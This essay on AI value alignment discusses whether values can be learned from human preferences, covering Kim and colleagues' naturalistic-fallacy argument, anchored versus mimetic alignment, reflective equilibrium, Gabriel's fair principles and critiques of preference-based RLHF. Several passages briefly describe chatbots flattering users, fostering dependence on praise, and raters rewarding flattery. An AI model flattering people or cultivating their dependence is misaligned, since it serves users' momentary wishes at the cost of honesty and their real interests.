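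When people agree on the facts but want different things, pooling measures how many are on each side. A million more raters would establish more precisely that 55% prefer the joke and 45% the plain answer, but not whether to use the Borda count, which favours the plain answer, or a majority vote, which favours the joke. A good argument for majority voting is the mathematician Kenneth May's proof that, with two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. But someone who thinks a badly affected minority should count for more will reject the first condition, and more ratings cannot show that they are mistaken.

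A developer can at least separate questions of fact from questions of value. People who have taught writing might predict well whether Ana's brother would revise his novel if she told him the truth. Whether she should risk hurting him for the sake of a better book is a question of value, and there the developer can report how opinions divide and explain the rule it used to turn those opinions into the chatbot's behaviour.

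## Whether values can be inferred from what people say and do

A developer who reports that 80 out of 100 users liked a flattering answer is stating a fact about those users. This fact is a reason to build a flattering chatbot only if the developer adds another claim, such as that chatbots should do what most users like. Kim and fellow philosophers argue that this claim can never come from the data. They developed and partly revised the argument in papers published in 2018, 2019 and 2021.

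### The argument

The conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain information that is missing from its premises. Everything a system learns by observing people is descriptive, meaning that it is about what people do or believe, including their moral opinions. For example, someone can accept that "many people find deception to be unethical" without condemning deception. So nobody can validly reach a normative conclusion, about what ought to be done, from observations alone. Kim and colleagues call the attempt to do so the naturalistic fallacy, a term the philosopher G. E. Moore coined in 1903. Their example is the argument that few people tell the truth, so not telling the truth is ethical.

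A logician might object that some valid arguments do lead from facts to a sentence containing the word "ethical". If few people tell the truth, it follows that either not everyone is truthful or deception is ethical, because an either-or statement is true whenever one of its halves is. Kim and colleagues therefore add the condition that the premises must ground the conclusion. If p stands for the premises and c for the conclusion, their rule is

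(c is normative) and (p fully grounds c) → (p contains a normative statement)

The either-or argument does not break this rule, because its validity does not depend on the words about deception. Replacing them with "deception is unethical" would leave the argument just as valid.

The rule does not imply that systems that copy people behave badly. A chatbot trained on kind people's messages may well be kind, but its developer cannot show that kindness is right merely by pointing out that people are kind.

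*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the argument to current training methods. It adds that someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep moral commitment, following a whim, conforming to others or misunderstanding the options. This is a separate problem, since even a perfect record of people's commitments would still be descriptive. The paper also criticises Constitutional AI, arguing that whether an answer matches a written principle is a question of fact. This criticism is less convincing because the principle is itself normative and so supplies the missing premise, though somebody still has to defend it.

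### Mimetic, anchored and hybrid alignment

Kim and colleagues call alignment mimetic when a system imitates human activity that relates to values, such as people's preferences, survey answers or remarks about right and wrong. They call it anchored when designers tie the system's behaviour to intrinsic values, which matter for their own sake. Their examples include honesty, fairness, health and happiness. Money is not an intrinsic value, because people value it for what it can buy.

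A mimetic machine would be about as honest as the average person. An anchored one would always be honest, apart from well-known exceptions such as lying to an armed madman who asks where your spouse is. Two people who both value honesty may disagree about whether a chatbot can tell Ana's brother that his novel is wonderful, because only one of them counts white lies as an exception.

Hybrid alignment combines anchoring principles with observation of what people do. Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned how to move among pedestrians by watching them. The pedestrians kept to the right, so the wheelchair did too. Kim and colleagues warn that the same method on a crowded New York street, where people jostle each other, could produce a "demon wheelchair". In 2018 they classified Johnson and Kuipers's wheelchair as hybrid because its designers had given it well-behaved people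 to copy. In 2019 they still thought choosing the training data this way avoided the fallacy, but objected that it did not show how principles and observations should fit together.

The wheelchair can usefully learn local customs by copying pedestrians. No ethical theory requires people to walk on the right, and in a city where pedestrians keep to the left, the wheelchair should too. It should not knock people over, and watching pedestrians is a sensible way to learn how to follow that principle locally. Jostling is also a local habit, but copying it would violate the principle. Recordings of pedestrians cannot show which habits are worth copying.

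A system that imitated human judgement perfectly would also reproduce faults that people do not notice in themselves. For example, Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people judge someone's conduct more harshly when they dislike its outcome, and that people who have cheated tend to forget moral rules.

### The premise that machines ought to have our values

Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values would let "Most people try to keep their promises" support the conclusion that machines ought to try to keep theirs. In 2018 Kim and colleagues accepted that this makes the argument valid, but rejected the premise. They argued that most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would cause harm. They also argued that the premise is self-defeating, because people do not want to have the values they observe in others.

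These replies work well against machines that copy behaviour, but they are weaker if "our values" means the standards that people endorse. Someone who exaggerates an expenses claim may sincerely disapprove of doing so, and the wish to be better than one's neighbours is itself a value that a machine could learn. The 2019 paper's stronger reply is that whole societies have condoned slavery and racism. A machine that learned the standards those societies endorsed would have learned to condone both.

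A developer could keep such attitudes out of the training data. Kim and colleagues point out that the machine's norms would then come from its trainers' ethical principles, much as a filter for trolls depends on a prior judgement about whom to believe. They consider this reasonable, provided that the trainers state and justify their principles.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, ask what facts could justify the premise that machines ought to imitate us. Their own argument implies that facts alone could not, but this is equally true of every other moral premise, including the ones they prefer. The premise therefore needs a moral defence, and narrower versions of it are easy to defend. For example, hardly anyone would deny that a chatbot should usually write answers of the length its user likes. Once a developer accepts that, users' ratings of long and short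 answers are the right evidence for deciding how long the answers should be.

### Tay, the Moral Machine and the fallacy

All three papers use Tay as an example of imitation gone wrong, and the first two explicitly present it as an illustration of the fallacy. It would be a poor illustration even if Tay had learned its abuse from users, which is doubtful. Committing the fallacy means concluding that something is right because people say or do it. Microsoft wanted Tay to learn how young people talk, and there is no sign that it regarded their tweets as a moral standard. When Tay posted abuse, the company deleted many of the tweets and apologised, so it evidently had some other standard.

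Kim and colleagues could reply that a company that publishes everything its bot produces by imitation is treating imitation as good enough, regardless of what the company believes. That is a fair complaint about Microsoft's lack of care, but Microsoft failed to predict what the bot would say rather than making a mistake about ethics.

Kim and colleagues also mention a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after discovering that data mostly from men had biased its predictions. This is closer to the fallacy, since Amazon wanted the tool to identify talented applicants and took its idea of talent from past data. Even so, Amazon may instead have made a factual mistake by assuming the data was a fair guide to ability. A clearer case would be a carmaker that programmed its cars with the Moral Machine's weights and defended those weights only by citing the public's answers.

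Kim and colleagues see no fallacy in Richard Kim's descriptive model of the Moral Machine's visitors, but they changed their view of the voting system built from the same data. In 2018 they summarised its reasoning like this:

1. People collectively gave the highest score to saving the passenger.
2. The option with the highest score is the right thing to do.
3. Therefore, saving the passenger is the right thing to do.

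Step 2 is normative, so the argument is valid. Kim and colleagues classified the system as a hybrid form of anchored alignment, with utility maximisation as its anchor. They still doubted step 2, because a vote can endorse an injustice. In the 1830s, for example, a Pennsylvania constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote.

In 2019 Kim and colleagues questioned whether any method of aggregating preferences could escape the fallacy. They also distinguished utility in utilitarian philosophy, where it means something good in itself, such as happiness, from utility in a model of voters, where it is a number representing what somebody prefers. A person may prefer to save an executive out of snobbery, so a high total score does not show that the outcome contains more happiness. Kim and colleagues also noted that the system's designers claimed only that it could make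 "credible" decisions.

The point about utility is correct, but the 2018 classification seems more accurate. Noothigattu and colleagues did give a reason to let a vote decide, which is that ethicists do not agree. A designer who accepts this reason has a normative premise. The Pennsylvania vote suggests that the premise is false as a general rule, but not that it is missing.

### The generalisation test

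Kim and colleagues want machines to follow principles that do not depend on public opinion. They explain the generalisation principle most fully. It is rooted in the work of the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, and starts from the idea that reasons that justify an action for one person justify it for anyone to whom they apply. People must therefore be able to believe, without being irrational, that their reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted in the same way.

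Suppose somebody steals a watch from a shop. Let C₁ mean that a person wants an item on display, C₂ that the person can get away with stealing it, and A that the person steals it. The plan of the thief, a, is

C₁(a) and C₂(a) ⇒ A(a)

The arrow means that the thief takes the reasons on the left to justify the act on the right. The plan passes the test only if the thief can rationally believe that this combination is possible:

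(everyone follows the plan) and C₁(a) and C₂(a) and A(a)

In other words, everybody who wants something from a shop and can get away with stealing it does so, and the thief can still get away with it. But shops would respond to so much theft by improving their security, which would make C₂(a) false. The plan fails the test, so the theft is wrong.

The test depends on whether shops really would respond this way, which is an empirical question. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners to predict what they would do. The owners' views on the morality of theft would not matter. Similarly, an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to arrive sooner fails the test if other drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance did this. A survey could help establish whether they would.

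Moral opinions can also matter, but only as facts about what people expect. In some places, drivers consider it wrong to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap, while in others they expect it and make room. A self-driving car should wait where pulling out would surprise people, because surprising them could cause an accident. Kim and colleagues analyse this case with a second principle, which requires an action to produce at least as much total benefit as any other ethical option.

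Their third principle, respect for autonomy, forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their consent. Suppose a pedestrian runs in front of a car with another car close behind. The driver should brake, because failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, while braking may not cause a collision. Public opinion has almost no role here, because physics determines what will happen.

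The generalisation test has trouble with some harmless plans. Suppose a woman swims at seven in the morning because the pool is empty then. If everyone who wanted an empty pool came at seven, it would be full, so her plan appears to fail in the same way as the thief's. She could redescribe it as a plan to swim whenever the pool is quietest, but thieves can redescribe their plans too. Kim and colleagues rule out some of these redescriptions by requiring each plan to state the most general reasons the person takes to justify the act. This requirement may not rule out the plan of a thief who sincerely chooses only shops whose owners would never improve their security, though the other two principles might.

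The swimmer is a problem for the test because she is obviously doing nothing wrong. This objection uses a moral judgement about a particular case as evidence against a principle.

### Moral judgements as evidence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, the philosopher W. D. Ross regarded the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, comparable to sense perceptions in science. He accepted that some of this data is misleading, and thought people should reject convictions that conflict with others that stand up better to reflection. On this view, a reliable survey of moral opinion can be evidence of what is right, but it cannot make anything right.

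Using moral judgements as evidence is consistent with the rule about valid arguments, because it adds the premise that careful people's judgements tend to be right. That premise is easier to accept than the premise that machines ought to have our values, because it is compatible with people sometimes being wrong.

Kim and colleagues discuss Ross in connection with Anderson and Anderson's program, which derived a principle from the intuitions of professional ethicists. They argue that checking whether ethicists tend to be right requires first identifying valid principles, and that one might then as well use those principles directly. In 2021 they added that, according to recent research, ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's.

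That research is a good reason to be cautious about anyone's intuitions. But requiring an independent check is too strict, because it would also rule out the senses, which we can check only by using them. We trust our senses largely because what we perceive mostly fits together, and because we can often explain the exceptions.

Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that if moral principles cannot be derived from morally neutral facts, we have little choice but to justify them by some kind of appeal to human judgement. Kim and colleagues would answer that their principles come from the logic of action and need no support from intuitions. Philosophers disagree about whether principles can be derived this way, and the 2021 paper does not defend the specific principles it uses.

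Reflective equilibrium, the method of John Rawls that Delphi's developers invoked, uses people's moral judgements without relying on all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It begins with considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose from the answer. Much public input does not meet these conditions. When Ana gives a heart to an answer that calls her kind, she has a personal interest in that answer. Delphi's crowdworkers had no stake in the disputes they judged, but often knew very little about them.

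Rawls also allows people to discard judgements in which they have little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that applies equally to filtering a dataset. Someone with far-right views might feel hesitant sympathy for equality. If they discarded every hesitant judgement, they would lose the ones that could have corrected their other views.

The next stage is to look for principles that fit the judgements, and to revise either the principles or the judgements when they conflict. Suppose Ana thinks it was right to praise her brother's novel to comfort him, but that it would be wrong for a doctor to comfort a patient with a false test result. Neither "comforting lies are acceptable" nor "never lie" fits both judgements. "Comforting lies are acceptable if nobody will rely on them" seems to fit both, until she learns that her brother is relying on her praise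 and is about to send the manuscript to publishers. She might then keep the principle and decide that she was wrong to praise the novel. Knowing how many people agreed with her original judgement would not have led her to this conclusion.

*Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) proposes basing alignment algorithms on reflective equilibrium, by combining high-priority principles with adjustments for particular situations. A program can look for conflicts between principles and judgements, as the later version of Delphi does. In Rawls's method, however, no principle or judgement has permanent priority, and a person considers the arguments and decides what to give up. If a developer fixes the principles or the procedure for resolving conflicts in advance, the result depends heavily on the developer's judgement.

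A more radical doubt is whether human moral judgements are evidence of anything beyond themselves. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped our values regardless of whether they were true. They compare this to learning that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia because somebody gave you a pill designed to cause that belief. The belief might still be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad call such arguments extremely controversial. The most sweeping version would not favour anchored alignment over learning from people, because it would also undermine any judgement about which anchor to choose.

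### Fair principles for people who disagree

People choose the anchors too, and they disagree about them. Many utilitarians think that maximising utility is the only basic principle, whereas Kim and colleagues apply it only to actions that pass their other two tests. They acknowledge that someone might prioritise the worst-off instead of maximising total utility. People who reject this combination of principles would still have to live with machines that followed it.

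In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) starts from this disagreement. He agrees that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, since people can be mistaken. A developer who wants a system to imitate a moral expert first has to decide who the expert is, and one who wants it to learn from everybody has to decide whether to include sociopaths. But Gabriel does not conclude that developers should look for the true moral theory, because in practice they can align a system only with beliefs about value, and even if they found the true theory, they could not expect to persuade everyone else of it. Building it into powerful technology anyway could lead to a form of domination.

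Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral outlooks could accept as fair. Some principles may already have wide support, as human rights do among people who justify them in different ways. Developers could also ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might also want chances for people to control it and limits on inequality. A third approach is to combine people's actual views through voting or public discussion.

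On this account, a system can be acceptable to the people it affects even if no one has proved its principles true. Surveys are useful because they can show whether people accept a principle, though people who accept the same wording may understand it differently. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but disagreed substantially about how to interpret them.

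Gabriel does not think acceptance is sufficient either. He thinks AI may need built-in limits to prevent oppressive or harmful practices, even in societies that widely support such practices. He also seeks fair agreement for a moral reason, that people are free and equal, which no survey could prove to someone who denied it. His approach still needs a normative premise, but one that people can accept without agreeing on a complete moral theory. *A Matter of Principle?*, which he wrote with Geoffrey Keeling, similarly argues that AI systems must operate in ways that can be justified to the people they affect.

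The justification a system needs may depend on its power. Dale and Saad suggest that there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user. They do not think the same is true of a system that could shape humanity's entire future.

### Preferences as evidence about a standard

Much alignment research treats people's preferences as equivalent to their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. IEAI (2026), a research institute in Munich, writes that most widely deployed systems are based on the same assumption.

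Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are a source of information about values but should not be the target of alignment. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. Two people may prefer the same answer, one because it is kind and the other because it seems accurate, and then choose differently next time. People may also have no preference between two options because they value them in ways that are hard to compare, as with poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom.

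Observing behaviour is not enough even to establish what a person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that the same behaviour is consistent with someone who pursues their preferences and someone who perversely acts against them. Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the perverse one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. This assumption is sensible, but researchers cannot derive it from the observed behaviour alone.

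Preferences also change, sometimes in response to the system meant to satisfy them. If a chatbot makes someone dependent on praise, giving them more praise will satisfy their new preferences but perhaps not the ones they had before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a developer needs a further standard to decide which preferences should count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that researchers often misdescribe RLHF. Developers typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it for themselves, so the ratings are evidence of how well an answer meets a standard. Which question raters are asked can change the result. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but some of them might also think it shouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a developer could give copyright holders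 a veto, and warn against confusing the rule for combining ratings with the standard of what is right.

This gives public input a legitimate use without making it the final authority. Raters can still misapply a standard, for instance by rewarding flattery because it feels helpful, so the developer needs another way to check what "helpful" should mean.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by AI systems should negotiate standards for each role a system plays. They suggest that a good assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave difficult personal choices to the user, and refuse to harm others. Like Kim and colleagues, they want to align systems with normative standards, but they would base those standards on fair agreement rather than on the logic of action.

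When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms they would hypothetically agree to. Somebody then has to work out what those norms are, and developers may be tempted to conclude that everyone would have agreed to the ones the developers prefer. Disagreement is less of a problem when a system has little effect on anyone except its user, because people who disagree can use different systems. Ana and her brother could have chatbots with quite different manners, and would need a common standard only for questions such as whether hers may help her deceive him.
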